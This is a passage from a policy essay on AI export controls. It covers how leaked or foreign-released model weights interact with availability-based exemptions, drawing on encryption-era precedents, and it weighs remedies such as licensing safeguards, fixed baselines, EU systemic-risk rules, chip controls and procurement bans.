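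In *new source of PGP sourcecode*, Hortmann (1995) reports that booksellers abroad stocked a book of PGP's source code. Hortmann, a mathematician at the University of Bremen, scanned the book because producing a legal version of PGP outside the United States had always been awkward.

Activists repeated this on a larger scale in 1997 with PGP 5.0, whose source code filled 12 volumes and 6,000 pages. By then the Commerce Department's rules explicitly left printed source code uncontrolled. The activists bought the books in the United States and took them to Norway to scan. In The Irish Times' *Publish and be scanned*, one of them described the group as "a handful of activists" who wanted PGP to spread to the whole world, and said that Zimmermann and his company had no part in the project. About 80 volunteers proofread the scanned text, according to *Text Formatting in Literary Works* (Antonomasia,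 1997).

The activists used a rule that depended on the medium, so it would have applied even to a book that sold no copies. Still, the episode is the best encryption precedent for strategic release, because the rule was in force, the participants knew about it and at least one of them explained the purpose of the release. Such projects became unnecessary in January 2000, when the government let people post public source code online after sending a notice.

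### Leaked models

Meta announced its LLaMA language models in February 2023 and offered them to researchers who applied for access. The models leaked about a week later. According to Tech Newsday's *Meta’s LLaMA leaks*, a user called "llamanon" posted two sizes of the model on the message board 4chan as a torrent, which lets downloaders share pieces of a file with one another. Someone then proposed adding the link to Meta's project page to "save bandwidth". *Meta ai language model llama leak online misuse*, a copy of a report by The Verge, dates the torrent to March 3.

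The joke about bandwidth suggests that whoever made it disliked the application process. It had nothing to do with export law, because the United States had no control entry for model weights until January 2025. Even that entry would not have covered LLaMA, because its threshold was 10²⁶ training operations. The larger leaked model had 65 billion parameters and would have needed about 256 trillion training tokens to reach that threshold, far more than Meta used.

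A model from the French company Mistral appeared on 4chan in January 2024 under the name "Miqu". Some users suspected that Mistral had leaked it on purpose, since the company often released models with little publicity. Mistral's chief executive, Arthur Mensch, blamed an "over-enthusiastic employee" of a customer with early access, according to VentureBeat's *Mistral CEO confirms leak of new open source AI model*. The leaked file was a compressed, watermarked version of an old model that Mistral had built on Meta's openly released Llama 2.

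The old model was still valuable. The Decoder's *Unintentional AI leak from Mistral becomes an unexpected powerhouse* reported that it equaled or beat Mistral's best open model in most early tests by users. No US availability rule for weights was in force, and nothing in Mensch's account suggests a regulatory motive. Still, the suspicion about Mistral shows a problem with any rule that treats leaks differently from releases, because a company that wanted to publish a model without taking responsibility could arrange a leak and blame a customer.

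#### Mythos and the threat of a ban

According to *A group of users leaked Anthropic’s AI model Mythos* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026), outsiders accessed the model without permission in April 2026, reportedly by guessing where it was located. The 2025 rule was still in the regulations, though BIS was not enforcing it. Despite the headline, the report describes access to the model rather than copied weights. Users with such access depend on the provider's servers, so the incident would not have made Mythos available in the sense the rule required.

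By August 2026 the US government was considering a ban on open-weight models (Udinmwen, 2026, *Chinese GLM-5.2 steals the spotlight after Hugging Face breach*). With or without an availability rule, a threatened ban gives developers a reason to publish early, as S. 266 did for Zimmermann. A developer that expects to lose the right to publish next year may release a model now instead of testing it for longer. Open-weight companies publish new models every few months anyway, so establishing that a particular developer released a model early for this reason would take a statement as direct as Zimmermann's.

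### Whether a leaked file counts as published

Software counts as published under section 734.7 once the public can get it with no restrictions on passing it on. The definition sets no condition on who releases the software. When BIS revised the definition in 2016, one commenter pointed out that it did not seem to address information posted by someone other than the rightful owner. BIS agreed and replied that other laws and regulations covered such cases.

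That reply can be read in two ways. Under the literal reading, a leaked file is published as soon as anyone can download it from an open website. Two other commenters had warned of a "loophole" and of "intentional abuse", but BIS still confirmed that published items are outside the EAR. The owner's copyright would not keep a leaked file under control either, because BIS does not count copyright as a restriction.

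On the other reading, leaked weights still carry restrictions, because the owner never permitted anyone to share them and may have required the original recipients to keep them secret. BIS did not say whether a nondisclosure agreement or trade-secret claim counts as a restriction. The literal reading fits the text better, but neither the definition nor BIS's explanation settles the question. BIS could have settled it by requiring authorization. The State Department had proposed a similar requirement for military technical data, and 30 commenters objected, but BIS declined to change its own rules in response.

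The file's status is separate from the leaker's liability. An employee who sends controlled weights to an accomplice abroad before posting them has probably made an unlicensed export. The leaker may also have broken a contract or stolen a trade secret. Gilmore argued in 1994 that revealing a trade secret was not illegal and that only contracts protected trade secrets, but Congress made trade-secret theft a federal crime in 1996.

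A government can also keep control of an item after publication by writing a rule that says so. The current regulations (eCFR) do this for ready-to-use gun files posted on the internet. A similar rule could cover certain model weights, but it would apply to everyone who posted them, including lawful publishers, and would raise the constitutional questions that the encryption cases left open.

### Releases from other countries

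A foreign developer can raise an American threshold without breaking any law or considering American interests. Researchers say China's embrace of open-weight models is narrowing its gap in AI capability with the United States, according to CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight*. Chinese companies would therefore probably have set the 2025 rule's threshold much of the time.

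Developers have commercial reasons to publish model weights, so a release that raises the limit is not evidence that they planned to raise it. But a foreign government could gain from such a release. If a Chinese company had published a model that raised the limit, American companies could have sent closed models below the new limit to China without a license under the entry for model weights. Some of those models might have been better than the Chinese one, because the comparison did not account for American developers' secret methods. The foreign government would still have needed an American company willing to sell or a chance to steal the weights from a less secure data center.

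Distillation complicates this further because a distilled model is neither a leaked copy of the original nor an entirely independent equivalent. *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models* (Zhou, 2026) describes Anthropic's report in October of industrial-scale attempts to extract its models' abilities. If a foreign laboratory trained a model on Claude's answers without permission and then published it, Anthropic's own work would help to raise the limit.

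Ignoring foreign releases would be a mistake, because American companies would need licenses to export models no better than ones their customers could download from China. The software industry made the same complaint in the 1990s. The United States also has little power to prevent the releases. According to Zhou, as of mid-October 2026 it had not banned Chinese open-weight models or put their developers on the Entity List, a list of foreign organizations that US exporters need a license to supply. It was relying on narrower measures such as procurement bans, which can reduce American use of a model but don't stop people elsewhere from downloading it.

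### Remedies and their costs

A government could count only lawful releases, so that posting stolen weights would neither exempt the stolen model from controls nor raise the limit for others. This would remove any reason to leak weights in order to change the rules. It would also disadvantage the victim, which would still need a license to export a file that its foreign competitors could download. Officials would have to find out who was responsible for the leak, which nobody managed to do for RC4, and the status of every comparable model might depend on the answer.

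Ignoring a leak also does not remove the copies. Pirate Face's *Turn AI into torrents that live forever* advertises links to openly released models "that can never be taken down". This is exaggerated, because a torrent works only while someone is sharing the file, but someone usually will share a popular model, and the same method works for stolen weights. If an availability rule is meant to avoid controls that don't keep anything from anyone, a leaked model that an adversary can run is as strong a reason against control as a lawful release.

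A rule limited to lawful releases would also fail to stop owners from publishing their own models strategically, because doing so is lawful. A narrower fix would be to ignore a company's own releases when calculating the limit for its closed models. The company in the earlier example could then publish its 2 × 10²⁶ model but would gain no exemption for the larger one. Its rivals would still gain exemptions for their closed models, so officials would have to watch for two companies taking turns publishing models to raise each other's limits.

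A waiting period of, for example, 90 days would delay the effect of a release on other models while the government tested the new model and decided whether to amend the rule. This would discourage strategic release because the average license application takes less time, so only a company that expected a refusal would gain by publishing and waiting. But exporters whose models really had been matched could lose sales to foreign competitors during the wait.

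The delay should apply only to the exemption, so that everyone remains free to publish. If developers had to wait for permission before posting weights, the rule would resemble the licensing of source code that a federal appeals panel held unconstitutional in 1999. Vagle thinks it is unclear whether weights are speech but argues that any licensing system for them should include First Amendment protections either way.

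Under case-by-case findings, a release would have no automatic effect. Officials would compare the published model with a particular closed one on the abilities that concern them, and consider how it became public. This approach would handle unusual cases best, including a staged leak or a distilled model, but it would be slow. Moonshot planned to publish Kimi K3 no more than 41 days after Z.ai released the weaker GLM-5.2. If a finding on GLM-5.2 had taken as long as BIS takes over an average license, it would have been out of date before it was finished. Companies would be unable to predict the result, and officials who disliked an exemption could stall, as Walker suspected officials were doing with encryption in 1993.

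Finally, the government could hold people liable for unlawfully exporting weights even after the weights became public and were decontrolled. This would leave the exemption in place for everyone else and deter people who have no sales to lose. It would work only if investigators could identify the leaker. Watermarks like the one in Mistral's file may help them trace a copy to the customer who received it, but they may be unable to identify or prosecute an anonymous poster in another country. An investigation can also draw attention to the material it is meant to suppress. Zimmermann says the investigation into him made PGP more popular.

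Penalties could extend to developers who guard their weights carelessly. A company facing a large fine for a leak would spend more on security, but it would also have reason to stop sharing weights with outside researchers and early customers. The Mistral leak came through an early customer, and LLaMA's probably came from someone Meta had approved. But most people with such access do not leak anything, and some are the specialists who would test a model's dangerous abilities before its release.

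## What classification by availability gives up

BIS exempted free mass-market encryption software in 2011 and published model weights in 2025 for much the same reason. The argument has five steps:

1. People can already obtain the item, or an equivalent, almost anywhere.
2. Those who would misuse it can obtain it too.
3. Controlling further copies therefore prevents little harm.
4. Control has real costs.
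5. Control should therefore end.

The last step follows only if the harm that control would prevent is smaller than the burden it imposes. A government has to estimate both, and evidence of availability helps it estimate only the harm prevented.

### Whether the item is already available

The surveys of the 1990s showed that foreign encryption products existed. Officials could fairly object that some were poor and that few came built into ordinary software, but the best reply was that someone with a secret to protect needed only one good program.

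The claim is beyond dispute for a published model, because every copy of the file is identical. It is much weaker when a government uses one model's publication to justify lifting controls on a different, closed model, unless officials have compared the two on each dangerous ability.

The supply of new open-weight models can also stop. *Knives Are Out for Open-Weight AI Models* (Uren, 2026) reports that in July 2026 Beijing was apparently considering export restrictions on Chinese AI technology, including open-weight models. Models already downloaded would keep working but would fall further behind closed American models each month. A control that was pointless one year could be useful the next, which is a reason to give any finding of availability an expiry date.

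### Whether the people of concern can get it

Major governments made their own encryption, but ordinary criminals had to find a program and use it correctly. The obstacles to using model weights are hardware and skill, but one capable person can remove both for everyone else by packaging a model as a ready-made tool.

Something like this seems to have happened in South Korea in late September and early October 2026, when someone breached several of the country's largest banks and other financial institutions within days. The House Homeland Security Committee (2026) cites public reports that the attacker used an open-source penetration-testing tool developed in China and powered by a DeepSeek model. The case is good evidence that criminals can get and use open models, but weaker evidence about what the model contributed, because an attacker with other tools might have succeeded too.

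Gupta and Reddie (2025), in *The LLM Mirage*, argue that adversaries may not need frontier language models because they can build weapons-related capabilities from task-specific systems, using specialized data, efficient algorithms and widely available hardware. This supports the claim that people who would misuse a model have alternatives, but it also counts against exempting every model below a computing threshold, since some of those alternatives would fall below it.

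### How much harm control would prevent

Even if most misusers can find an equivalent, a license requirement might stop the few who cannot. The value of stopping them depends on how much harm they could do.

Suppose 1,000 people would misuse a tool, and 950 of them could get an equivalent elsewhere. Control stops 50. If each would cause $10,000 of damage, control prevents $500,000 of damage, which might not cover the cost of running the licensing system. Now suppose instead that only one of the 1,000 would cause serious damage, but that it would come to $10 billion. If that person is equally likely to be any of them, control has a 5 percent chance of stopping the attack:

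- 0.05 × $10 billion = $500 million

The equivalent is equally available in both cases, but the expected benefit of control is a thousand times larger in the second. A defender of the availability rule can reply that someone able to do $10 billion of damage is probably skilled and well funded, and so more likely than the others to find the equivalent. That would lower the 5 percent, perhaps by a lot, though nobody could say how much.

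The reply was fairly persuasive for encryption, because an encryption program can hide a serious crime but does not supply the means to commit one. It is less persuasive for a model that helps amateurs make a pathogen, because the model would supply the means to the people small obstacles would otherwise stop.

*Why Washington's AI Export Control Couldn't Hold* (2026) treats the withdrawal of the June 2026 order after less than three weeks as a sign of how hard the order was to sustain while comparable capabilities remained available elsewhere. However, the Commerce Department withdrew it only after Anthropic had added safeguards and accepted commitments. Even a control that fails to deny access can be useful in bargaining with the company that provides it.

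### What control costs

CSIS's *Anthropic and the Export Control Dilemma* describes how hard it is for officials to avoid controlling either too little or too much. If they control too little, an adversary may gain a military capability. The article describes the consequences of controlling too much as equally dire but harder to explain.

The harms of encryption controls included lost sales and weaker security at home. For AI, some of the evidence of harm comes from competitors' advertising. Lawfare reported that after the June order, the Japanese laboratory Sakana promoted its Fugu Ultra model as having "frontier capability without the risk of export controls". The American defense contractor Palantir advised customers around the world to use open-weight models so that they could control their own fate. Brokat built a business in the 1990s on similar complaints about American encryption,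 though advertising alone does not show that AI sales have been lost.

Export controls can also make people less safe. Bloomfield, Khawam and Schnabel (2025) warn in *How U.S. Export Controls Risk Undermining Biosecurity* that rules meant to prevent the spread of biological weapons may be increasing the risk from them. This harm is easy to overlook because it affects safety, which the rules are meant to improve. For example, a license requirement that delayed a foreign laboratory's defensive work by two months would improve safety only if it prevented enough misuse to outweigh the delay.

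None of these drawbacks depends on whether the item is available elsewhere. A government might decide to accept them for a model that had no equivalent.

### Futile control and dangerous models

A finding that an item is available shows, at most, that controlling it is futile. It does not show that the item is safe, because a model can be both freely available and extremely dangerous.

In April 2026 Anthropic limited Claude Mythos Preview to selected organizations because of its hacking ability. Five months later, according to the House Homeland Security Committee, an American developer reported that the newest open-weight model from the Chinese company Zhipu (Z.ai) could build complete exploits without human help at a level comparable to Mythos Preview's. The committee added that anyone could strip the model's safeguards for a few thousand dollars of computing. A rule that compared the two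 models on exploit-building would now free Mythos Preview from control, even though it would be as able to break into a hospital's network as it was in April, unless the hospital had since fixed its software.

The committee concluded that Chinese models no longer remain safely six months behind in critical areas such as cybersecurity. This slightly overstates its own example, which implies a lag of about five months, and Epoch AI estimated a lag of six to seven months for GLM-5.3. The lag still exists, but it gives a government that relies on it for protection only a few months.

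A government could separate the two judgments by requiring action whenever it finds that a control would be futile. If officials exempt a hacking model from controls because everyone already has an equivalent, they have also established that attackers have one. That finding could trigger warnings to software companies and funding for repairs. The encryption rules had no such step and mostly did not need one, because a foreign buyer's use of strong encryption did not put anyone's computer at risk.

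### First releases and the problem of speech

An availability rule acts after an item has spread, so it cannot stop the first release of a new capability. The 2025 rule's entry for model weights would not have required a license from the first company to publish a model far more dangerous than any before it. In *Beyond the Binary*, Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel (2025) value open models for research and broader access but stress that nobody can recall them after release.

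A government that wants to prevent a first release has to decide before publication whether to allow it, which means some form of licensing. In the United States, that raises the question of whether the material is speech, which the encryption cases left unresolved.

Rozenshtein (2024), in *There Is No General First Amendment Right to Distribute Machine-Learning Model Weights*, argues that people use source code to express ideas to one another, while weights function mainly as instructions for a machine. A later Lawfare article takes nearly the opposite view, arguing that language models are models of expressive activity and so have a clear claim to the strongest constitutional protection. It accepts, however, that governments can regulate AI systems.

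Rozenshtein is more persuasive on the comparison with source code, because nobody can read a trillion weights the way a programmer reads a page of code. But a researcher who publishes weights so that others can check an experiment is also communicating with those people, so courts could reasonably treat that release differently from a company's distribution of a product.

Vagle's proposal to build First Amendment protections into any licensing system would avoid waiting for the answer. The Supreme Court described the basic protections in *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965), a film censorship case. The censor must decide quickly, justify any refusal, and allow a prompt ruling by a judge. The *Bernstein* panel found in 1999 that the encryption licensing rules lacked adequate safeguards of this kind.

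For model weights, those principles might mean a fixed 30-day deadline, release by default if officials miss it, and a written standard based on specific dangerous abilities. BIS would have to review weights about twice as fast as it reviews an average license application. It would also have to give a judge its evidence, which could include a working attack or a classified test. Courts have procedures for reviewing secret evidence, but a developer that cannot see the test would find it hard to dispute the result.

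Under Vagle's approach, the government gives up some speed and discretion, but a licensing system would be more likely to survive a lawsuit and harder for officials to use against a company they disliked. The standard could also apply to a model that has no public equivalent, a case that an availability rule leaves unaddressed.

### How small risks add up

Suppose a government allows any release that raises the success rate on a dangerous task by less than five percentage points over the best public model. The best public model succeeds 10 percent of the time, and each new release adds four points.

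| Release | Success rate | Gain over the previous release | Gain over the starting point |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Starting point | 10% | | |
| 1 | 14% | 4 points | 4 points |
| 5 | 30% | 4 points | 20 points |
| 6 | 34% | 4 points | 24 points |
| 10 | 50% | 4 points | 40 points |

Every release passes, and after ten of them the public has a tool that succeeds five times as often as the original, although no official ever approved a change that large. At one release a month, this would take less than a year.

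The problem is that the baseline moves. Each release adds to what people can already do, so the next release is compared against a higher baseline. Ten developers could each assess their own model honestly and find a small addition, even if the ten additions together are large.

Officials could instead measure every model against a fixed starting point. If they allowed a total gain of 20 points, the sixth release would fail. Its developer could fairly complain that the five earlier releases added most of the total gain, and that blocking the sixth would prevent only four more points because the fifth is already public.

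That complaint is strong for a single release but weaker for the whole series, because officials who accept it at the sixth release will have to accept it at the seventh for the same reason. With a fixed baseline, they can at least see when the total change has become large, though they may still decide that stopping one developer would be unfair or useless.

A floating threshold turns this pattern into law. The 2025 limit for closed models rose with the best published model, and its formula did not account for harm. If the computation needed to match the best published model had doubled every year after reaching 10²⁶ operations, the limit would have risen about a thousandfold in ten years. The rule set no maximum, though BIS could have amended it at any time.

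The floating threshold could have a ceiling. The limit could rise automatically up to a stated level of dangerous ability, after which officials would have to approve each increase. They might find that they were controlling a closed model even though an equally capable one was already public, which the floating threshold was meant to avoid. But they would have decided openly whether a delay was still worth something.

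### Why encryption was an easier case

The US government also ended up with no key-length limit on mass-market encryption, but it had made most of its concessions by 2000, when it allowed retail exports of any key length. Little was left to concede because keys soon became long enough for almost any purpose. A 128-bit key has about 3.4 × 10³⁸ possible values, and a computer that tried a trillion every second would need about 10¹⁹ years to try them all. A 256-bit key provides a margin against quantum computers and other surprises, but an ordinary user would notice no difference.

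There is no known level of capability beyond which further improvement stops mattering. A rule that exempts any publicly available model would cover today's models and future models with abilities nobody has seen yet. Officials can test existing models to judge what exempting them gives up, but they cannot do this for future models.

Encryption mainly protects its users, and one person's strong encryption usually does not weaken another's, though ransomware gangs do encrypt their victims' files and demand payment for the keys. By contrast, a capable AI model helps find flaws whether the user means to repair or exploit them, so wide access strengthens both attackers and defenders.

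The blogger thezvi argues in *The Once And Future Fable #5* that defenders need a better model first, because attackers can do a lot of damage while repairs are under way. Thezvi therefore disagrees with the argument for wide access that the best answer to a bad person with a dangerous model is a good person with the same model, and considers equal access a bad case, although not the worst one.

Suppose an attacker with a new model needs two days to turn a flaw into a working attack, and a software company needs 30 days to write a fix and get it to customers. If both receive the model on the same day, customers are exposed for 28 days. Giving the company the model 28 days earlier would eliminate that exposure.

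Because open models lag behind closed ones, defenders can get a head start without export controls if closed developers share their models with them early. Anthropic did this for selected organizations through Project Glasswing. But a few months' notice does little for a hospital that is outside the program or patches its software only once a year. The approach also fails if the first developer to build a model with a dangerous ability releases its weights immediately.

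### What openness provides

The benefits of open weights are a better argument for them than the claim that control is futile. Tech Policy Press credits open models with promoting competition and letting businesses adapt AI to specialized uses. The House investigation found that American companies were adopting Chinese models for similar reasons, namely cost, customization and near-frontier performance.

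In the summer of 2026, Nvidia, Meta, Microsoft, Dell, IBM, Hugging Face and more than 20 others made the same point in a joint letter against banning open weights, according to CEPA. Several of them sell the chips, servers or hosting that open models need, so the letter reflects their interests. OpenAI signed days later, which is more significant because most of its business is in closed models that compete with open ones.

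Openness also lets outsiders scrutinize models. The *TamperBench* team could attack the safeguards of the models it tested because it had the weights, and CAISI could test GLM-5.2 without asking Z.ai. A closed developer decides which outsiders may run such experiments. Farahany reports an argument that people who worry about bias should favor openness, because researchers can then audit the weights, while people who worry about catastrophes should favor closure. By that account, little evidence supports either approach. The evidence on scrutiny is somewhat better, at least for safeguards, because tests of open models exposed failures that their developers had missed.

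A bank can run an open model on its own computers for defensive work and keep its code private. It also cannot lose access to the model overnight, as Fable's customers did in June. Requiring developers to identify everyone who downloads a model would destroy much of this value. Just Security makes that objection to export controls on open models and adds that the controls would do little about domestic misuse.

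These are reasons to have open models even if no equivalent exists, but they do not justify exempting every open model from safety duties. An availability rule is a poor way to act on them because it gives a useful translation model and a dangerous hacking model the same exemption.

### Reach as a reason for stricter rules

The European Union treats wide distribution as a possible reason for more regulation. Under its AI Act, general-purpose models with "systemic risk" carry extra duties, including testing, risk reduction and incident reports. According to *Recital 111*, a model can present such a risk because of its capabilities or its reach.

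A model is presumed to belong in this class if its training used more than 10²⁵ operations. The European Commission can also designate a model after considering seven criteria in an annex to the EU AI Act, such as benchmark results, training data and the number of registered users. Under the annex, a model is presumed to have a high impact on the market once at least 10,000 registered business users in the EU have access to it. Reaching that number counts toward the stricter duties but does not trigger them by itself.

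The reasoning makes sense for harms that grow with use. If a model gives a seriously harmful answer once in a million requests, it will give about one every ten days at 100,000 requests a day, and about 1,000 a day at a billion requests a day. Wide use can also leave thousands of businesses with the same flaw at once.

Export officials consider whether they can keep a model from an adversary, while the Commission considers how much damage it could do in ordinary use. Wide distribution makes the model harder to withhold and increases the damage it could do. The two approaches are compatible, so a government could stop requiring export licenses for a model because it is popular and, for the same reason, require its developer to test it more carefully.

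The European criterion fits hosted models best, because their providers know how many businesses have registered. An open-weight model could be used by 100,000 companies without any of them registering. The Commission could still designate it as having systemic risk on other grounds, and the Act's relief for open-source models does not cover models with that designation.

The European standard is not entirely fixed either. The Act defines high-impact capabilities as those that match or exceed the capabilities of the most advanced models, so the standard rises as the frontier advances. But the recital also calls for adjusting the computing threshold as algorithms improve, so the threshold can fall as well as rise. A provider can also ask the Commission to reconsider a designation. Since August 2, 2026, the Commission has been able to inspect models, restrict their access to the market and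 fine providers up to 3 percent of global turnover or €15 million, according to *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026).

### What governments can still control

A government that ends the license requirement for a model's weights still has other tools. Khawam argues that export controls can still reduce the risks of open-weight models after publication, but "only at the right chokepoints". A chokepoint is a place where a government can stop or inspect a supply that has to pass through it. A file that anyone can copy no longer has one, so officials have to look at what people need to use the file.

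#### End uses

BIS can block sales of mass-market encryption for certain weapons uses, but published weights generally fall outside the EAR, including its ordinary controls on use. BIS can still restrict some help that Americans give to foreign weapons programs, even when they supply nothing on the control list.

NSPC's *Beyond Export Controls* says it is nearly impossible to prove from code or changes to weights that an exporter knew what a model was for. A contract to install and maintain a system for a foreign army is much better evidence, as it was under the encryption rules.

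Officials could also try to control the technical information in a model's answers. But Just Security points out that the relevant rules were designed for separate transfers between known parties, and fit poorly with a service that answers unlimited questions from users who may be anonymous.

#### Chips and destinations

Running a large model for many users takes many chips, which cannot be copied. BIS's November 2026 rule on data centers that rent computing to Chinese and certain other companies exempts the recommendation systems of online shops and social media. The rule also requires a license to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, because of the risk that someone will divert the chips. Companies headquartered in the United States do not need this license if they meet reporting conditions.

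These controls can limit how many copies of an open model a foreign government runs and how quickly a foreign laboratory trains the next one. They do little to stop a criminal who rents 20 chips for an afternoon. Just Security similarly argues that export controls in general may delay and hinder an adversary but cannot determine who leads in AI.

For smaller users, the International Center for Law & Economics recommends focusing more on cloud services, APIs, identity systems and monitoring. A cloud company can close the account of a customer who uses an open model to attack banks. The customer can switch to another company or buy hardware, but either option takes time and leaves records.

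#### Companies and procurement

Governments can also act against the organizations that make the models. In July 2026 Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that distillation attacks amounting to theft could put sanctions and Entity List designations "on the table", according to Truth on the Market's *Open Models, Closed Minds* (2026). The House report notes that Zhipu is already on the Entity List, so there is at least one exception to Zhou's account of Washington's restraint toward Chinese developers. The listing makes it harder for Zhipu to buy American technology, but it did not prevent Zhipu from publishing what the committee describes as the most capable open model for cyber operations.

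Procurement is the most direct tool, because a government can decide what it buys regardless of how widely others use a product. The annual defense bill of December 2025 ordered the removal of DeepSeek's models from Pentagon systems within 30 days, according to Lawfare. The House report makes 12 recommendations, according to *US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke* (Smalley, 2026), including barring Chinese models from federal contract work and from sensitive functions in critical infrastructure, evaluating those models systematically, and developing American open-weight alternatives.

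The chairmen, like the European Commission, see wide adoption as a reason to act. They compare Chinese models to telecommunications equipment from Huawei and ZTE. Another House committee warned about that equipment in 2012, but American carriers kept buying it because it was cheap and worked, and Congress later had to fund a $5 billion program to replace it.

The comparison with phone networks is only partly apt. A phone network depends on its supplier for repairs and updates, whereas a downloaded model can run on American servers without a connection to its developer, which removes one danger. But inspectors would find a model harder to trace than a radio on a tower, because a company can rename the model, retrain it and build it into another product without telling customers where it came from.

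The committee's answer is an "AI bill of materials", a list of the models inside a product. Encryption exporters already do something similar when they classify a finished product that contains someone else's code. Such a list would help a federal agency enforce its purchasing rules and help a bank find out whether a newly discovered flaw affects it. It would depend on suppliers knowing and disclosing which models they had used, and it would have no effect on an attacker, who does not need to buy from an approved supplier.
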